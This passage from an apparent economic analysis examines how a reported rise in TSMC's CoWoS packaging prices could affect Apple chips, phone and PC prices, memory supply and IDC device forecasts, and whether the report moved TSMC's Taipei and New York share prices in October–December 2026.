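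The M5 Ultra, which Apple (2026) introduced in August for the Mac Studio, joins two M5 Max chips. Apple calls the connection UltraFusion and says it has a bandwidth of over 4.4 terabytes a second (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple M6 and M5 Ultra*). Apple doesn't say which TSMC process joins them. When the first Ultra chip came out in 2022, some outlets reported that it used CoWoS-S, but TSMC later identified the process as a version of InFO with silicon bridges.

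### Does Apple use CoWoS in its servers?

There is no public evidence that Apple uses CoWoS. Apple launched its own AI servers in 2024 using the same family of chips as its Macs. Since late 2024, press reports have said that Apple is developing a dedicated server chip, code-named Baltra, with Broadcom. If Baltra uses HBM, it will probably need CoWoS or a competing process, but Apple hasn't disclosed the design.

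The cost would be trivial for Apple. If it bought 200,000 server chips a year and paid $300 more for each, as Nvidia might for each Rubin chip, its bill would rise by $60 million a year, compared with annual revenue of over $400 billion.

### Gaming cards and PC processors

Current gaming cards don't need CoWoS because their memory sits on the circuit board, which is much cheaper than putting HBM on an interposer. AMD sold some gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019 but went back to ordinary graphics memory. Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series consoles use single-die AMD processors and don't need CoWoS either.

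Some PC processors use advanced packaging. AMD's Ryzen X3D chips have extra memory bonded to the processor with SoIC, and its large Ryzen AI Max laptop chips use fan-out wiring similar to InFO. Intel packages its own Core Ultra chips, so TSMC's packaging prices don't apply to them, though Intel buys some of the dies from TSMC.

Nvidia's GB10, the processor in its small DGX Spark desktop for AI developers, is a possible exception. It has two dies joined by what Nvidia calls 2.5D packaging, a term that covers CoWoS and several other processes. Even if GB10 does use CoWoS, DGX Spark is a specialist machine, and its price is a poor guide to the price of an ordinary PC.

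### Shared plants, machines and materials

CoWoS could still affect consumer chips by taking space and equipment used to package them. In 2023, Taiwanese newspapers reported that TSMC was moving some InFO work out of its Longtan plant to make room for CoWoS. Press reports place the WMCM lines for Apple at TSMC's Chiayi site, where TrendForce also expects CoPoS production. These processes use many of the same kinds of machine, including die bonders, moulding presses and grinders.

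The fine glass cloth that stiffens AI chip substrates is also used in substrates for phone chips, and press reports in early 2026 described Apple trying to secure its own supply in Japan. This is evidence that AI demand can make phone parts scarce, but not that a higher CoWoS price would make them more expensive, since TSMC's customers would pay more for packaging without using more glass.

In August, a shortage of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, was holding up Apple's new phones, according to TechSpot's *Apple's A20 Pro production is going smoothly, except DRAM supply is bottlenecking* (2026). About $1 billion of processor wafers were reportedly waiting at TSMC because the memory to package with them hadn't arrived. With InFO, Apple could have finished the processors and added the memory later, but WMCM joins the two at the wafer stage.

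At the widely reported price of about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, $1 billion buys 33,000 wafers, enough for perhaps 16 million phones. Without the DRAM, Apple couldn't have finished those phones even with more packaging lines.

### Higher prices for ordinary packaging

Outside assembly and test companies (OSATs) often package ordinary phone and PC chips. According to two versions of the October report, OSATs were preparing to raise prices by a further 10–20%, but TechSpot reported that they had not done so by mid-November.

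If packaging and testing all the chips in a phone costs $15, the reported 10–20% increase would add $1.50–3. This is the most plausible way for the packaging price rise to raise the cost of a cheap Android phone, but the amount is a rough guess and the further increase is still conjecture.

### Wafer prices

The evidence for higher wafer prices is much better. A 2nm wafer might yield about 500 good A20 Pro processors. At $30,000 a wafer, each would cost $60. The 5–10% basic increase that Nikkei reported for 2027 would add $3–6 to each processor. Apple could pay a different price because it is one of TSMC's largest customers and negotiates its own terms.

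Android phone makers usually buy processors from a designer such as MediaTek or Qualcomm. The Taiwanese designers who expected their gross margins to fall by 4–5 percentage points would need to raise their prices by about 4–5% to recover the added cost dollar for dollar. A phone with $100 of their chips would then cost $4–5 more to make.

Those costs should appear in chip shipments around March or April 2027, and TechSpot reports that chip designers want to agree new prices with their customers before then. Prices are hardest to raise on cheap chips. If buyers refuse to share the cost, some designers are prepared to drop products or leave markets and use their wafers for more valuable chips. The makers of the cheapest devices could therefore pay more and also lose suppliers.

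The rise in wafer prices doesn't depend on the CoWoS increase. TSMC had reportedly finished most of its 2027 wafer negotiations by July, three months before the packaging report. AI demand is helping to push up both prices.

### Memory turned towards AI

AI demand affects the price of a phone far more through memory than through anything else. HBM and phone memory start on similar wafers, and Micron, one of the three big memory makers, has said that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. At that ratio, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin chip take up as much wafer area as the memory in 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory for their CPUs.

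The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Korean press reports put the price of a 12-gigabyte phone memory package at about $70 in late 2025, up from $33 at the start of that year. That $37 increase is larger than all the wafer and packaging effects above combined, and memory prices have continued to rise since.

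More CoWoS capacity could make this worse for phone buyers by leaving less memory for phones. Another 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month, used for chips like the B200, would need about 31 million gigabytes of HBM. If memory makers converted ordinary production lines to supply it, they would give up enough memory for nearly eight million phones a month, or about a tenth of the phones IDC expects companies to ship in 2027. The packaging shortage may therefore be helping phone makers slightly by limiting how much HBM Nvidia can use.

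### What IDC expects devices to cost

IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Those rates imply average prices of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026. IDC also expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, which would add about $126 to the price of an $800 PC.

| IDC forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone shipments | 1.09 billion, down 14.0% | 953 million, down 12.6% |
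| Average phone price | About $585, up 28.7% | $682, up 16.5% |
| PC shipments | 255 million, down 13.9% | 227 million, down 11.2% |

*Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) also attributes the fall in PC shipments to sharply rising DRAM and NAND costs, which are squeezing manufacturers and pushing cheap machines off the market. IDC doesn't expect memory supply to improve until the second half of 2028.

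The rise in the average phone price exaggerates how much more a buyer of the same kind of phone will pay. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) explains that the average is rising partly because companies are selling fewer cheap phones. IDC expects phones under $200 to fall from 42% of shipments in 2025 to 19% in 2027. If those phones cost $130 on average and no phone changed price, this shift would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585, more than half of the expected two-year increase. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect, since some phones leave the under-$200 group only because their prices rise.

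Forecasts for 2026 smartphone shipments have also changed. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July phone makers thought the decline might be only a single-digit percentage. In August, IDC forecast a 16.7% fall, but in December it returned to its earlier forecast of 14%. Shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

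TSMC sees the same weakness. On the October earnings call, C.C. Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were still affecting consumer and price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 as a result (张's transcript). He didn't specify which components. TSMC's phone revenue still rose 10% from the previous quarter, probably helped by Apple's new phones, while its much smaller consumer electronics business fell 12%. Demand for expensive phones is weakening less. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments to fall 15.8%.

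### How much could come from the CoWoS report?

The reported CoWoS rise can't have caused the 2026 increase in phone prices. In August, two months before the CoWoS report, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) already forecast that the average phone price would rise 27.6% to $581 because of memory. IDC's December figure is only about $4 higher.

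Yicai Global's *Global Phone Shipments to Fall This Year Amid Rising Prices, Reports Predict* (2026) lists chip costs as a cause alongside memory. Those costs could include wafers and ordinary packaging, but like memory costs, they were already rising before October.

A high estimate for 2027 assumes that TSMC raises WMCM prices by 20% and that OSATs charge 20% more for ordinary chips. Based on the guesses above, this might add $5 to the cost of making an iPhone, or 0.5% of the price of a $1,000 phone, and $3 to the cost of making an Android phone without WMCM. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by $97 that year. iPhones and MacBooks may become more expensive, as the Wallstreetcn article warned, but CoWoS would explain little of the increase.

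## Did the report move TSMC's share price?

The report had no clear effect on TSMC's share price. The shares rose in Taipei and New York within a day, but other news was lifting chip shares in general, and TSMC soon lagged behind them. A selloff in AI-linked shares then pulled the price down. By 4 December, TSMC's New York price was 18% lower than on the day of the report, almost the same fall as for chip companies overall.

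### The record of 5 October

TSMC's ordinary shares trade in Taipei, and its American depositary receipts (ADRs), each representing five ordinary shares, trade in New York. Both prices were already high in late September, even though US bond yields had reached levels last seen in the 2000s and high yields usually hurt share prices. The ADR closed at $456.94 on 29 September, according to 張's *油價回落、公債殖利率攀升 美股費半漲逾1%、台積電ADR漲0.90％* (2026). Two days later, the Taipei shares closed at NT$2,510 (三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台股大漲413點！這些族群成資金焦點 台積電漲30元*).

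TSMC's Taipei shares rose 3% on 5 October to close at a record NT$2,575. 凤凰网's *台积电股价收涨3%创历史新高* (2026) put the company's value at about NT$66.78 trillion. The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, gained 2.55% that day. In New York the ADR also hit a record, reaching $481.14 about 15 minutes after trading began, according to 每日经济新闻's *台积电再创新高 总市值达2.5万亿美元* (2026).

In Focus Taiwan's *Taiex surges 1,200+ points to record high as Fed fears ease* (2026), dealers gave two connected reasons for the gain. Weak US jobs data had made investors less worried that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, and American technology shares had rallied the previous Friday. 凤凰网 also reported that TSMC was discussing a partnership with Elon Musk on Terafab, in which it would help run a chip factory in Texas. Musk had confirmed the talks, but they probably explain little of the gain, since TSMC rose only slightly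 more than the Taiex.

### Why New York puts a higher value on TSMC

On 5 October, five TSMC shares cost NT$12,875 in Taipei, at NT$2,575 each. That was about $405 at NT$31.8 to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by the turnover figures in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 0.22%* (2026). In New York, an ADR representing five shares cost $481, or 19% more. The company was worth $2.1 trillion at the Taipei price and $2.5 trillion at the New York price.

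Traders would normally close a gap like this by buying shares in Taipei, converting them into ADRs and selling those in New York. But Taiwan's rules limit the creation of new ADRs. Converting ADRs into Taipei shares is easier, but it would mean exchanging a $481 ADR for $405 of shares. Traders can also buy in Taipei and bet against the ADR, though they will lose money if the gap widens. American funds that prefer to trade at home therefore keep paying extra.

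Only about a fifth of TSMC's shares trade as ADRs, so $2.5 trillion overstates the company's market value. Valuing the ADRs at their own price and the remaining shares at their Taiwan price gives about $2.2 trillion.

The gap was still about 18% on 27 October, at the rate of NT$32.4 to the dollar implied by Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 0.61%* (2026). The Taiwan dollar had fallen about 2% since the record, which would lower the ADR by about 2% even without news about TSMC if the Taipei price and the New York premium stayed the same.

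### The fall before and after the October results

American chip shares began to fall almost immediately after TSMC's record. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies traded in the United States, fell for eight straight sessions from 7 to 16 October. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had warned that some AI investment resembled a casino, and investors were asking whether the industry's spending would pay off. 張's *銀行財報亮眼難抵AI投資疑慮 美股費半連5跌、台積電ADR漲0.17%* (2026) also mentions fears of competition from the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

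On 14 October, the day before TSMC's results, investors in Taipei sold its shares to take profits while the Taiex rose (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares rise as TSMC retreat limits gains* (2026)). TSMC's ADR fell 3.4% that day and the semiconductor index fell 4.3%. On 15 October the Taiex dropped 3.41%, its sixth-largest daily loss in points, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC's results came out after the Taipei market had closed, so the drop was not a reaction to them.

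TSMC's quarterly profit set a record for the sixth time in a row, although its gross margin slipped. The ADR still fell 1.8% to $422.25, twice the percentage fall in the semiconductor index (張, *投資人轉向AI以外標的！美股道瓊漲556點、費半連7跌 台積電ADR跌1.8%*, 2026). The next day, TSMC's shares fell NT$20 in Taipei while the Taiex rose 0.3% (三立新聞網, *台股收盤／台積電跌20元拖累！台股漲141點 記憶體、光學股走強*). Investors had probably already expected a record profit.

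Bargain hunters returned on 19 October, when TSMC's ADR rose 1.84% to $420.22 (張's *AI買盤回流投資人逢低買進！美股費半上漲1.61%、台積電ADR勁揚1.84％* (2026)). Taiwan's market fell again on 22 October, then closed for a four-day break and reopened on the day of the CoWoS report.

### The November selloff

The worst falls came in November. Two Reuters stories from 19 November describe the causes. The Korea Times' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026) cites concern about the AI trade and interest rates. It also reports that AMD's shares fell 9.2% during the day, after the research firm Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund was betting against the company. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026) reports a market estimate of a 94% chance of a December rate rise.

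Nvidia's shares had lost 28% since the start of November, and 陈 (2026), in *史上最大IPO之后，美股崩了*, connects the fall to Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive. 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 2%대 급락...앤트로픽 상장에도 AI 매도세 확산*, attributes AMD's troubles to Hunterbrook's allegation that the company had broken export rules on China, which AMD denied.

Shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading on 19 November after the largest initial share sale in history. The semiconductor index rose as much as 4.74% that day but closed 2.41% lower, at 9,419 (now財經's *美股走勢丨三大指數收市齊挫逾2% 道指瀉1101點*). Nvidia fell 3.3%, the Nasdaq 2.25% and the S&P 500 2.02%, its fifth straight daily loss. Since 27 October the S&P 500 had lost 7%, the Nasdaq 10% and the semiconductor index 18%.

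黃's *費半週線仍收紅 日月光ADR週漲9%* (2026) puts the semiconductor index at 8,409 on 20 November, 43% below its June peak. If both closing figures are right, the index lost nearly 11% in a single day. It then recovered part of the loss but remained volatile. After gaining about 12.6% in three sessions, it fell 2.59% on 2 December (黃's *費半回跌2.6% 台積電ADR跌2%* (2026)) and 6.4% on 4 December.

| Close | TSMC ADR | Change since 29 September | Semiconductor index | Change since 29 September |
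|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $456.94 | – | 12,629 | – |
| 13 October | $445.12 | −2.6% | 12,209 | −3.3% |
| 16 October | $412.61 | −9.7% | 11,137 | −11.8% |
| 27 October | $436.87 | −4.4% | 11,483 | −9.1% |
| 27 November | $353.34 | −22.7% | 9,187 | −27.3% |
| 4 December | $358.41 | −21.6% | 9,362 | −25.9% |

TSMC's shares performed slightly better than the index over the whole period, and much better than those of its smaller rival UMC, whose ADR fell 44% despite UMC's own price increases.

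TSMC's Taipei record from 5 October probably still stood in early December. If the shares did pass it, the most likely day was 6 October, when the Taiex set another record, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close at record high but fall short of 50,000 points* (2026). The index rose only 0.22% that day, so any gain in TSMC was probably very small. By 28 October the shares were at NT$2,425. They would have had to rise more than 6% from there to pass the record, which is unlikely given how far chip shares fell in November. Even if the premium on TSMC's New York shares had disappeared, its Taipei shares would have cost only about NT$2,320 each on 4 December.

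### TSMC's shares on 27 and 28 October

Taipei's 27 October session ended before New York opened, so the first three sessions after the report ran in this order:

| Session | TSMC | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei, 27 October | +0.63% | Taiex +0.12% | +0.5 points |
| New York, 27 October | +2.95% | Semiconductor index +3.60% | −0.7 points |
| Taipei, 28 October | +1.04% | Taiex +2.04% | −1.0 points |

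Only the first session fits the idea that the report lifted TSMC's shares, and even there the evidence is weak. Taipei was catching up with a rally in New York on 26 October, and TSMC was up about 0.5% in the morning, according to 吳 (2026), in *〈台股開盤〉四日連假開門紅 台積電、鴻海領軍漲逾500點 記憶體、機器人走揚*. ASE, a packaging company, was up by almost the same amount, and some versions of the report said that packaging companies would raise prices too. Several memory makers were up by 5% or more, so neither TSMC nor ASE stood out as it might have if the report had lifted its shares.

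The timing of the gain doesn't suggest that the report moved the price either. Cailian's version of the report was on 东方财富网 at 13:12, 18 minutes before the close. At 13:25 TSMC was at NT$2,390, only NT$5 above its previous close. The other NT$10 of the gain came in the closing auction, which matches the day's last orders at one price (黃's *台股震盪逾900點驚險收紅！投信大買236億撐盤、外資期貨減空1,254口* (2026)). Large funds often trade in that auction for reasons unrelated to the news.

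Comparing TSMC with the Taiex also understates the difference between TSMC and the rest of the market, because TSMC makes up roughly 40% of the index. Without TSMC, the index would have fallen about 0.2% on 27 October and risen about 2.7% on the 28th. Over the two days, TSMC gained 1.7% and the rest of the market about 2.5%.

Most coverage gave other reasons for the rally. 張's *Anthropic IPO熱潮持續延燒！美股費半勁揚3.6％、台積電ADR大漲近3%* (2026) attributes New York's gains on 27 October to Anthropic's plan to sell shares and a fall in the oil price. AMD rose 5.45% that day and Nvidia 0.9%, although both would have to pay more for CoWoS. In Taipei, 林's *台股狂飆 939 點「破底翻」！除了 AI 之外 你沒看懂的「三星警報與柳樹防線」* (2026) credits the rise on the 28th to Anthropic's share sale, demand for Taiwanese memory and the stability of the Taiwan dollar, without mentioning packaging prices.

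One financial commentator, 葉育碩, did bring up the CoWoS price rumour after Taiwanese share futures gained 600 points in the evening session of 27 October (三立新聞網, *台股夜盤狂飆600點！台積電CoWoS傳漲價2成 葉育碩直言：終究靠台灣人*). He also pointed to heavy buying by Taiwanese funds. Evening trading in Taipei overlaps with the New York session, so the futures were probably following the American rally.

Trading in New York on 28 October is a poor test of the report's effect on TSMC's share price. The news was more than a day old by then, and the Federal Reserve was finishing a two-day meeting on interest rates.

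### Why one day's move proves little

TSMC's shares often move differently from the semiconductor index for no obvious reason. On 20 October the ADR rose 1.16% while the index fell 0.29%, according to 張's *財報利多抵銷AI投資疑慮！美股漲跌互見道瓊漲529點 台積電ADR漲1.16％* (2026). Over the six sessions from 13 to 20 October, the two differed by an average of 0.9 percentage points a day, more than the 0.7-point difference on 27 October. Six turbulent sessions are a small sample, but they show that ordinary trading could easily hide a modest effect.

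Any effect should have been modest. The price rise might bring in an extra $2–4 billion a year, about 2–4% of TSMC's gross profit. The shares might therefore gain 2–4% if investors were certain the price rise would happen, believed it would last and had not already expected it.

None of those conditions held. The report came from unnamed sources, and a CoWoS price rise might not outlast the shortage. Talk of higher packaging prices had also been circulating since June, and investors buy shares on what they expect to happen. A rough formula for the effect of a report is:

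change in share price = change in the probability of the rise × what the rise is worth

Suppose investors thought a CoWoS price rise was 60% likely before the report and 80% likely after it. If the price rise is worth 3% of TSMC's share price, the report should lift the shares by 0.2 × 3%, or 0.6%. A shareholder couldn't distinguish that from a normal daily change in the share price.

The small reaction is weak evidence about whether TSMC will charge more. Investors may have ignored the report because they didn't believe it, or because they had expected the increase for months.
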